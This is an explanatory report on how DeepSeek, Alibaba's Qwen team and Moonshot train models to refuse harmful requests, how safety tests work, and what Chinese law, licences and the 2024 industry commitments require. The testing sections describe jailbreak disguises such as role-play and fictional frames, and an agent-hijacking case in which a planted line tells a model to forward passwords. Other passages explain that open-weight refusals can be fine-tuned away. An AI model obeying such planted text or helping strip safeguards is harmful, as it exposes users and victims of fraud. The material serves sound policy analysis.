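# Safety training and safety disclosure at DeepSeek, Alibaba Qwen and Moonshot

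## The three developers and what safety post-training means

DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot AI are Chinese developers of large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. All three publish open weights, which are trained model parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on China's open-weight developers, describes openness as a gradient, from models the developer keeps in-house to models the public can download under various licences. The three companies occupy several points on that gradient because each also hosts its models, which users reach through an app or through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests.

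Safety training is the part of a model's training meant to make it decline requests for help with serious harm. Safety disclosure is what the developer publishes about that training and about tests of the trained model. Both matter more for open weights than for a hosted service, because a developer can quickly fix a model on its own servers but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

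### The companies and their releases

The computer scientist Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek. The South China Morning Post reports that the company is based in Hangzhou, and VentureBeat describes it as a spin-off of the quantitative investment firm High-Flyer Capital Management. R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, made DeepSeek known worldwide in January 2025. By September 2026 the company was preparing to list in Shanghai, according to *China's DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash model*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

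Qwen is the model family of Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, reports that Qwen models had been downloaded more than one billion times by January 2026 from Hugging Face, the main public repository for model weights, and counts 113,000 variants built by other developers. Alibaba has gone back and forth on whether to release the weights of its largest models. Jordamøn dates the first major closed release, Qwen3-Max, to September 2025. In August 2026 Alibaba promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*). Three months later it kept Qwen4-Max closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). In December it released the weights of a much smaller Qwen4 model (TechNode, 2026, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal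 input and million-token context*).

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was founded in 2023, according to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*. It is based in Beijing and backed by Alibaba (Shah, 2025, *Moonshot debuts Kimi K2 Thinking, Claims to surpass GPT-5 in agentic AI*), so two of the three developers have a financial tie. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports a valuation of about $50 billion and a possible Hong Kong listing in early 2027.

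The DeepSeek dates in the table come from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the company's running record of what its API serves.

| Developer | Model | Date | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | 26 December 2024 | Open |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | Open |
| DeepSeek | R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Open |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Open |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Open |
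| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Preview 24 April 2026, full release 13 August 2026 | Open |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 10 September 2026, new version 17 October 2026 | Open |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | Mostly open |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | April 2025 | Open, except Qwen3-Max (September 2025) |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 | 16 February 2026 | Some open, some hosted only |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6-Plus | Early April 2026 | Closed |
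| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | Preview July 2026, release 3 August 2026 | Promised for the following week |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | Closed |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Early December 2026 | Open |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Open |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | Open |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | Early 2026 | Open |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October 2026 | Promised by 4 November |

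### How a model learns to refuse

Suppose a user asks for a copy of a bank's login page that will collect customers' passwords. A base model, which has only been pre-trained to predict the next token (roughly a word or part of one) across a huge body of text, has no settled policy on phishing. It continues the request in whatever way its training text makes likely, perhaps with working code, perhaps with more questions of the same kind. Moonshot AI published Kimi K2 as both a base model and a post-trained one. On the model card, the document that accompanies a release, it offers K2-Base to builders who want full control over fine-tuning and K2-Instruct, the post-trained model, for ordinary chat.

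Post-training is everything that turns the raw model into the finished one, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. A person or another model writes the answer the developer wants, which for a phishing request might be a short refusal with an offer to explain how to recognise fake login pages. The training program then gives each token of that answer a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token. If the model gives the refusal's first word a probability of 0.02, the penalty is about 3.9; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The program adjusts the parameters to reduce the total penalty, and repeats this over many examples. These must include harmless requests that resemble the phishing request, such as a question on training bank staff to spot fraud, each with a helpful answer, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse anything that mentions phishing.

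Written examples cover only a small part of what users ask, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. Annotators mark the better of two answers to the phishing request, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the standard formulation, the predicted probability that annotators prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If a refusal scores 2 and a working phishing page scores −1, the predicted probability that annotators prefer the refusal is about 95%.

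Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the model. The model might write four answers to the phishing request: two clear refusals that score 2 each, an evasive lecture that scores 1, and the working phishing page, which scores −1. The average is 1. DeepSeek's method for R1 makes answers above the group's average more likely and answers below it less likely, so the refusals become more likely, the phishing page becomes less likely, and the lecture stays about as likely as before. An extra penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model limits the damage when the reward model gives wrong scores.

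Post-training methods vary between developers. According to the European Open Source AI Index, the first DeepSeek chat model combined supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation, which learns from the same pairs of better and worse answers but needs no separate reward model. Reinforcement learning can also leave out safety. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, for accuracy and format, using a program to compare its solution to a mathematics problem with the known answer. The phishing request has no known answer to compare against, and neither reward trains a model to refuse it. A company can therefore do a great deal of post-training with little of it directed at safety.

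### Three layers of protection

Training a model to refuse in this way is one of three ways a developer can act against misuse. Before post-training, the developer can filter the training data so that the model is never trained on certain material. After training, it can filter the hosted service's inputs and outputs.

DeepSeek describes the first two in a short public document, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*. It says its filters remove hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and potentially infringing text before pre-training. The list omits malware and weapons chemistry, so it reads more like content moderation than an attempt to keep dangerous skills out of a model. The passage on post-training deals mostly with question-and-answer pairs and the handling of user data. Only in its last sentence does DeepSeek mention safety, saying that it constructs specialised safety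 data to align the model with human values, but it gives no quantity, categories of harm or test results. DeepSeek published a much fuller account in September 2025 with its R1 paper in *Nature*, which describes a reward model for safety and reports safety test results. The European Open Source AI Index rates DeepSeek's models as more open than some big-name rivals but too closed for serious auditing. In late 2026 both Moonshot and Alibaba claimed to use more targeted data filtering that removes material that teaches attack skills.

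The hosted filter is a separate piece of software from the model. DeepSeek calls its own a risk control system. Since 13 November 2026, DeepSeek's change log has listed "safety check" as a parameter that API customers can switch on. When it is on, the service reviews the prompt and the answer and returns a refusal marker if it finds a risk. DeepSeek tells customers who serve the public to enable it. Two people can therefore send the phishing request to the same model on the same servers and get different results, depending on whether the check is on.

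A person who downloads the weights gets the effects of data filtering and the trained-in refusals, but not the hosted filter. The same is true for customers of any other company that downloads the weights and rents out access, unless that company adds its own filter. One option is a guard model such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. DeepSeek acknowledges this gap in its release policy of 3 December 2026. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), the company plans to test candidates for download with the service's protections switched off.

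Anyone who downloads the model can also remove its refusals, because they are a pattern in the parameters, which the downloader can train further. To remove the refusal of the phishing request, the downloader repeats supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of request, this time with a compliant reply as the target answer. The model does not need to relearn web design, since refusal training taught it to withhold that ability but did not remove it. This is why Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, a newsletter commentary of December 2025, calls guardrails on open weights trivial to remove, and why *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for open-weight models, warns that nobody can contain such a model after release. Data filtering should hold up somewhat better, because a downloader who wants the missing skill has to find material and train the model on it, which is more work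 but still possible.

In the best documented case of outsiders changing a DeepSeek model's refusals, they made the model refuse more. In September 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that they had retrained to block political topics, toxic speech and incitement to crime. DeepSeek does not appear to have taken part, according to *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025). Huawei reported that general performance fell by less than 1%. Because Huawei used 1,000 of its own chips, the project is little guide to how few resources someone would need to remove refusals, but it does show that a model's refusals can change substantially with little change in its abilities.

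### What safety tests measure

Testers use "safety" to mean four different things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

A direct test sends harmful requests in plain words. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the number of harmful answers divided by the number of harmful requests, so lower is better. A jailbreak test sends the same requests disguised to get past the refusal, for example as a role-play, a code or a long fictional frame. An agent hijacking test gives the model a harmless task and access to files or email. The attack is hidden in something the model reads, such as a line in an incoming message telling it to forward the user's passwords. The correct response is to ignore that line and finish the task, not to refuse. A fourth test counts refusals of harmless requests, which is necessary because a model that refused everything would look perfect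 on attack success rate alone, with a score of zero.

Many published results for direct requests and jailbreaks use HarmBench, a public benchmark. The paper that introduced it, *HarmBench* (2024), criticised earlier evaluations as too narrow and too hard to compare, and ran 18 attack methods against 33 language models. The benchmark sorts harmful requests by form and by subject, including cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) highlights the "contextual" requests, which place the harmful aim inside a realistic situation and tend to raise the attack success rate. A language model classifier judges whether each answer is harmful. Two models "tested on HarmBench" may have been tested differently, because testers can send the requests alone or through any of the attacks, and can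 use the whole set or a small sample.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. A tester has 100 harmful requests, including the one for the phishing page. When the tester sends them plainly, the model refuses 96 and answers four, an attack success rate of 4%. The tester then adds a story to each request. The phishing page is now requested by someone who needs it as a prop for a fraud course for bank staff. This time the model answers 60 of the 100. Its training examples mostly paired refusals with blunt wording, so it learned to refuse blunt wording. The fraud course request looks much like the legitimate questions that the same training rewarded it for answering helpfully.

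The reported success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If a disguise works 30% of the time and each try is independent, the probability that at least one of five tries succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, so two testers could honestly report 30% and 83% for the same model.

Business Today's *DeepSeek R1 Safe AI model launched by Huawei with focus on safety* (2025) reports that, by Huawei's figures, DeepSeek-R1-Safe blocked nearly 100% of politically sensitive content in routine use but about 40% when requests used role-play, indirect scenarios or coded prompts. Its overall score was 83%. Jackson applies the near-100% figure to 14 kinds of common threat, so the two reports differ on what Huawei counted. If the overall score were a weighted average of the two rates, roughly 70% of the test requests would have been plain and 30% disguised. With those proportions reversed, the same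 model would score about 58%.

A verdict on any model in the table thus depends on the answers to five questions.

- What did the developer train? Alibaba says it added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to Qwen4-Max, as Stan reports. That describes an effort, and a test would still have to show whether it worked.
- What did the tester test? Plain requests, jailbreaks, hijacking and harmless requests each need a result of their own.
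- Which version answered, and by what route? The API name "deepseek-chat" led to V3 in December 2024 and to V3.2 a year later. On 31 July 2026 DeepSeek replaced V4 Flash with a model of the same size and architecture in which only the post-training was new, and post-training is where refusals come from.
- Who ran the test? Huawei graded its own model, and the developers' own safety scores have the same weakness until someone else repeats the test.
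- What did the developer publish? When V3.2 came out, Transformer found no mention of safety evaluations in its system card and pointed out that DeepSeek might have run some and kept the results to itself. Gaps of this kind seem to be the norm. An analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis in October 2026, known here through the Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, found published safety results for 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, or about 31 models.

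## What Chinese rules, licences and terms of use require

One possible reason Chinese developers publish so few safety results is that the law already requires them to report results to the government. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must test it and submit the assessment to the government, which publishes the names of the services it accepts but not their scores.

### The 2023 measures

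The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued with six other agencies. They took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 lists content that a service must not produce, starting with incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, and also including terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and harmful false information. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation and health when they choose training data and run the service.

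Article 17 requires a safety assessment and a filing from any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots. The developer applies through the regulator's provincial office and submits its own assessment report, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its set of test questions.

Article 2 limits these rules to services offered to the public in China, and exempts organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service. Article 22 counts an API as a service. Neither article mentions publishing weights, so uploading them to Hugging Face probably does not by itself require a filing. If a company downloads Qwen and uses it to build a public chatbot in China, that company becomes a provider and the duties fall on it.

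Some duties still affect the weights indirectly. Article 7 requires lawful training data, which leads developers to filter it, and the assessment gives them a reason to train the model to refuse some requests. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all run public chatbots in China and have little reason to train a second version for export. Other duties make sense only for a hosted service. Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal output to stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. The provider must also warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law through the service, and keep a record.

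### The test and its pass marks

The national standard for the assessment is GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. The "T" means that it is recommended, not compulsory, but a company that wants its filing accepted has little choice but to follow it. The standard adopted the scheme of TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024 that sorts 31 risks into five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights such as privacy, and inaccuracy in services where errors are dangerous, such as medical information.

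TC260-003 sets these pass marks:

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
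| Harmless questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A model can therefore pass even if it gives 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and answers 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. The harmless questions in the last row must cover topics such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

These marks barely cover the dangers that most concern foreign testers. TC260-003 tells providers to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for the use of models to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for any of these risks. A developer could comply in full without ever measuring whether its model helps with an attack on a power grid. The industry's voluntary commitments of December 2024 address such risks more fully, but no regulator enforces them.

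### The draft export controls

Proposed export controls cover malware more directly. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the proposed bans include AI technology that generates malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if the technology meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the entry also covers self-replication and escape from sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run untrusted software. Technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, which defenders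 use as much as attackers do, would need an export licence.

In published answers reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry says it is concerned about misuse. It warns that non-state actors could obtain such tools and says that controls should keep AI under human control.

A separate entry, on the weights of large general models, would require a licence to export the core technology of any model that meets one of three conditions: at least 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on some measure. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the first threshold. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of it. Four models passed the second, among them Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max,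 but none from DeepSeek. The third condition is much vaguer. The draft names no ranking body, and the measures include usage, training efficiency and "safety performance", so a model could need a licence because it ranks among the ten safest in the world.

That oddity suggests this entry is not mainly about misuse. ChinaTalk groups the controls on frontier models with those that protect intellectual property, and the cyber entries with those that protect the state. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors, who also thinks the draft is more than the routine revision the ministry describes, because it targets industries in which China has a growing advantage.

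For open weights, the exemptions matter more than the thresholds. The controls don't cover AI technology that is already in the public domain, for example through an open release. Under the draft, a developer that wants to publish restricted technology for the first time can use an "automatic" licence. The ministry says this lets a company export as soon as it reports the export, but no procedure for technology exists yet. Colville notes that an automatic licence for importing goods usually takes ten working days.

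According to Akin, the automatic licence applies only to the restricted entries, so it would not help a company that wanted to publish technology covered by the malware ban. It is unclear whether that ban could cover a general model such as Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4. Writing malicious code is only one of many things a general model can do, and the entry seems aimed at dedicated attack technology. If a model met the thresholds but its weights were already online, the public-domain exemption would let them stay online. The draft therefore gives developers a reason to publish early, as ChinaTalk points out for the parameter threshold.

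The ministry says that offering a restricted model through an API, an app or a website does not count as exporting its technology, and neither does offering a lightweight version that runs on the user's own device. Installing the full model on infrastructure abroad does count. The distinction is based on the transfer of technology rather than the harm a user could do with it, since a foreign customer could ask for the same phishing page through the API as from an installed copy.

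The public consultation ended on 15 November, as Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) confirmed two days later. On 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. One part has bound companies since 16 October. Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters of any listed technology must register with the commerce ministry before the export.

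### What China cleared in October 2026

In late October, The News International reported this registration under the headline *China clears DeepSeek and MiniMax for global AI deployment*. MiniMax is another Chinese developer of open-weight models. A Reuters report in The Standard, *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use*, also described the registration as approval. Both stories are based on a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV.

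The post itself makes a narrower claim, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration process and the procedures for open-sourcing and authorising overseas use, as quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). MiniMax confirmed this in a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange, reported in Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026), which refers to export registration for several recently released and expected models. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the post named no model versions, destination countries or individual authorisations.

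The registration does not appear to have included a safety review. According to Exame, the form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its purpose and its estimated value. ChinaTalk also lists a question about the secrecy grade and one about exports without a contract, which may be meant for open releases. Neither account mentions test results. Exporters also decide for themselves whether the duty covers their technology. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal stresses in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that registration is not an export licence. Officials may have asked for more in private, but the post appeared six days after the duty began, which left little time to test a model for dangerous abilities.

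It is unclear which DeepSeek technology needed registering, because none of its models reached two trillion parameters. Colville suggests that V4.1 Flash might count as a global top-ten model, since it ranked first for usage on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek also published DeepInfer, software that makes models run faster, and the draft lists inference acceleration among the core technologies. Colville expects the authorities to monitor open releases more than obstruct them, but notes that the mechanism would let them delay or block a release later. Doing so over misuse would be the closest thing in Chinese law to a safety check on weights.

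### What the licences forbid

The developer's licence is the document that travels with the weights. For most of these models it says nothing about harm.

| Release | Licence | Does it forbid harmful use? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek Model License | Yes, with a list | Pass the restrictions on to later users |
| DeepSeek R1 and later models | MIT | No | Keep the copyright notice |
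| Qwen2.5, most sizes | Apache 2.0 | No | Keep notices and mark changed files |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen License | Only a general duty to obey the law | Request a licence above 100 million monthly users |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen Research License | Only a general duty to obey the law | Non-commercial use |
| Qwen3 open models | Apache 2.0 | No | Keep notices and mark changed files |
| Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking | Modified MIT | No | Display the model's name in very large products |

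DeepSeek's earlier licence, from October 2023, prohibits military use, any attempt to exploit or harm minors, and spreading false information to harm others. It also prohibits harassment, discrimination and fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights. It has no specific ban on malware or weapons chemistry and covers them only through a general ban on breaking the law. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must require the next user to follow the same restrictions.

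The company dropped these restrictions in January 2025, when it released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with a work as long as they keep the licence notice. DeepSeek also expressly welcomed the use of R1's output to train other models. It put the updated V3 weights under the same licence that March. But DeepSeek built two of the smaller "distilled" R1 models on Meta's Llama, so Meta's licence, which includes a policy on forbidden uses, still applies to those two.

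Moonshot changed the MIT licence to require any commercial product built on Kimi K2 to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently in its interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Under the Qwen License, a developer who uses the model or its output to train another model and then distributes that model must write "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the documentation. Both clauses secure credit for Moonshot and Alibaba, but neither restricts harmful uses such as fraud.

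It is debatable how much was lost when DeepSeek dropped its list of prohibited uses. The list probably had some effect on businesses, because companies with legal departments read such terms and a hosting platform can cite a breach when it removes a modified model. It probably had almost no effect on deliberate misuse, since a licence is unlikely to stop someone planning fraud when the criminal law has not. DeepSeek also could not have kept the list and met the standard definition of open-source software, which bars licences from discriminating between uses.

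### What the hosted services forbid

Users of the app or the API accept a contract that sets rules and gives the developer some means to enforce them. DeepSeek's terms of use, as they stood in 2025, forbade illegal, hateful and pornographic content, among other things. They also gave the company the right to review users' inputs and the model's outputs, build filters and keep a database of the features of illegal content. The company could warn users, restrict functions, and suspend or close accounts.

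Alibaba and Moonshot come under the same Article 14 when they serve the Chinese public, so they too need the power to cut off users. Under TC260-003, a provider should suspend service to anyone who enters illegal or harmful material three times in a row or five times in a day. Users of Alibaba's closed models, such as Qwen4-Max, accept only the service terms, because the weights can't be downloaded and so have no licence.

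Outsiders can hardly tell how often any of this happens. OpenAI and Anthropic publish periodic reports on accounts they have closed, describing the fraud, hacking or propaganda involved. None of the three Chinese developers appears to have published a comparable series, at least through 2025. Companies select what goes into such reports and present themselves favourably, but without the reports there is no public evidence on whether the monitoring catches serious misuse or mostly political speech.

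### The same request in two places

If a user in China makes the phishing request in the DeepSeek app, the company can have a record of the request and an account to link it to, whether or not the user gets the page. If the user keeps rephrasing, the third attempt in a row should lead to a suspension under the 2024 document. If DeepSeek finds that the user is running a fraud, Article 14 requires it to act against the account and tell the authorities.

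A foreign programmer who sends the request through the API has also accepted terms, but the Interim Measures protect the public inside China, not fraud victims abroad. If the optional safety check is off, the main obstacles are the model's refusal and any review DeepSeek carries out afterwards.

A third person downloads R1 and runs it on a rented server. DeepSeek does not see the request, or any attempt to reword it or to train the refusal away. R1's MIT licence has no clause against this use. The server company may have its own terms, but it would normally investigate only after a complaint. Fraud law applies where the user and the victims live, but it usually comes into play after someone has lost money. If the user ran the original V3 instead, they would also breach DeepSeek's licence, but to enforce it DeepSeek would have to discover the breach and then sue someone it cannot identify.

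## The December 2024 AI Safety Commitments and the reports that followed

DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to test their models before publishing the weights, which Chinese law probably does not require. On 24 December 2024, they and 15 other companies endorsed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), six voluntary pledges from the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) that cover a model's development through to its deployment. The date comes from Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19*. China's industry ministry guides the alliance, and the ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), runs the alliance's secretariat. There is no set penalty for breaking a pledge, so the pledges are most useful where outsiders can check whether companies keep them.

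### Who signed

| Type of company | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Language model start-ups | DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| Internet and cloud groups | Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance's Volcano Engine |
| Vision, speech and business AI | Megvii, SenseTime, iFlytek, 4Paradigm |
| Telecoms and hardware | Huawei, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary |
| Internet security | 360 |

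The list gives registered company names, and an unofficial English copy includes "Beijing DeepQuest". There is little doubt that this is DeepSeek, since Concordia AI and the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) both name DeepSeek as a signatory.

Moonshot is not on the list. Honor, Vivo, Sangfor, Qi An-Xin and ZTE had joined by July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai. That made 22 signatories, and CAICT still gave the number as 22 in January 2026 in its research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, so Moonshot appears not to have signed in the first year. Alibaba is one of Moonshot's investors, but Alibaba's signature commits only Alibaba.

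### The six commitments

In the first commitment, on organisation, each company promises to name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up a specialised team, and write down how it identifies and responds to risks. It also promises to set "realistic safety risk baselines" and to take "appropriate safety measures" when it open-sources a model. The open-source clause matters most for DeepSeek and Alibaba, but it is very loose. Either a warning in the model card or a full test of the weights with the hosted filter switched off might satisfy it.

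A safety team can also have little influence. CAICT describes this problem under a heading that translates roughly as "a small department can hardly move a big group". It observes that large companies usually place AI safety inside one business department, while the work involves research, IT and legal staff in other departments.

Under the testing commitment, specialists must red-team a model (attack it as an adversary would) before each release or update. For large models, the signatories prioritize testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The text does not mention help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so a company could limit its testing to whether its model gives sound medical advice.

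The timing makes this pledge hard to assess for DeepSeek's first releases. V3 came out two days after the signing and R1 less than four weeks later, so DeepSeek must have done most of any testing of V3 before it made the promise. The later R1-0528, V3.1 and V3.2 all count as updates under the text, so DeepSeek should have red-teamed each one. But the commitment doesn't require a company to publish the results, or even to confirm that a test took place, so the lack of safety evaluations in the V3.2 system card doesn't prove that DeepSeek broke its promise.

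The next commitment covers data protection. Signatories promise to detect data poisoning, in which someone adds bad examples to the training data to corrupt the model. They also promise to encrypt operational data, restrict access to it, and stop models from revealing business secrets or users' private information. These measures protect the company and its customers from leaks. The commitment does not require signatories to remove attack techniques or weapons chemistry from the training data, so it has little bearing on whether a model will write a phishing page.

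The infrastructure commitment covers the hardware and software on which the company runs its AI. Signatories agree to monitor these systems, run regular penetration tests on them, and prepare an emergency procedure that assigns responsibility in advance. The commitment does not cover the computers of people who download the models and run them themselves. For example, CAICT notes that people who install DeepSeek's models privately often use Ollama, a program for running open models, which by default opened a network port without requiring a password. An attacker could then reach the model remotely and extract sensitive information or shut the service down.

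Transparency is the commitment that outsiders can check most easily. A signatory promises to disclose its safety governance measures, describe what its model can and can't do, and inform the public of potential risks "through model documentation, service agreements, or others". Under that wording, a company can disclose risk by warning in its terms of use that the model makes mistakes, without releasing any test scores. The very low rate of published safety results among Chinese models is therefore consistent with the pledge's wording, though hardly with a broad reading of it.

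Finally, the companies promise to advance safety research and share their findings. In the 2024 text, this includes looking for bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in two kinds of system in particular: AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, and embodied AI, such as robots. This is the closest the six commitments come to addressing the loss of human control, but the companies promise only to research the problem and do not make release depend on the results.

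### How the text differs from the Seoul commitments

Seven months earlier, 16 companies had agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among them. The two texts overlap a good deal but differ on what happens when a model turns out to be dangerous.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
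|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk | Thresholds at which severe risk becomes intolerable, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" baselines that each company sets |
| If safeguards can't keep risk within the limit | Do not develop or deploy the model | No rule |
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | Before release or update, with priority to general abilities and five fields of use |
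| Main public document | A safety framework, due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | Governance measures, model limits and risks, with no deadline |
| Outside assessors | Explain what part they play, if any | General oversight by "all stakeholders" |
| Open release | No specific rule | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| User data | No specific rule | Encryption and access control |

Under the Seoul commitments, a threshold is a level of danger that a company sets in advance. The company can define it by the model's capabilities, the estimated risk, or the safeguards in place, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed it. The company then checks how close each model comes to the threshold. If a model gets too close, the company adds safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. If no safeguard brings the risk back below the threshold, the company has promised not to develop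 or deploy the model.

Suppose a developer finds just before an open release that its new model can guide a beginner through an attack on a hospital's network. Under the Seoul rules, it would first try safeguards, such as training the model to refuse these requests. But Seoul signatories should consider how well a safeguard holds up against foreseeable misuse, including by people who download the model and train the refusals away. If the remaining risk is still above the threshold, the developer would have to keep the weights private. A company that had signed only the Chinese text would have to follow its own process for handling the risk and tell the public about it. It might well decide to withhold the weights, but it has not promised to, so it could publish them with a warning.

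The baselines in the Chinese text could be developed into thresholds, and CAICT seems to want something similar. In a January 2026 report, it advises developers to define how much frontier risk they will accept, because that decision shapes what they release, and it gives OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an example. But CAICT is a think tank, and its advice adds nothing to the commitments DeepSeek and Alibaba signed.

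### Do the two converge?

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, makes the best-known case for convergence. Singer notes that both texts promise red-teaming, openness about what models can do, and internal structures for safety. He thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one because some of the wording is identical. He also sees a familiar pattern in Chinese diplomacy, in which Beijing launches a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risk, in November 2023.

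Singer also argues that a voluntary text from AIIA and CAICT may be an early draft of a rule. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials produced recommendations and a joint industry pledge, which later became a foundation for Chinese regulation of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

Singer acknowledges that red lines are central to the Seoul commitments and missing from the Chinese ones, and suggests that the government did not want to look restrictive while it was trying to revive the economy. He also notes that the Chinese text is more thorough on data and infrastructure and includes a line on open source. He says both texts promise red-teaming to identify severe threats, but the Chinese red-teaming commitment does not name severe threats as the target.

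The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, is more sceptical. It considers the December pledge a perfect example of "imagined convergence" and urges caution about claims that China worries about the same dangers as Western developers. This is partly because Chinese policy documents define the term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, ambiguously, so foreign readers can easily read their own concerns into it. The pledge's text supports this caution on the point most relevant here, because a signatory could carry out all six commitments without measuring whether its model helps with a serious attack.

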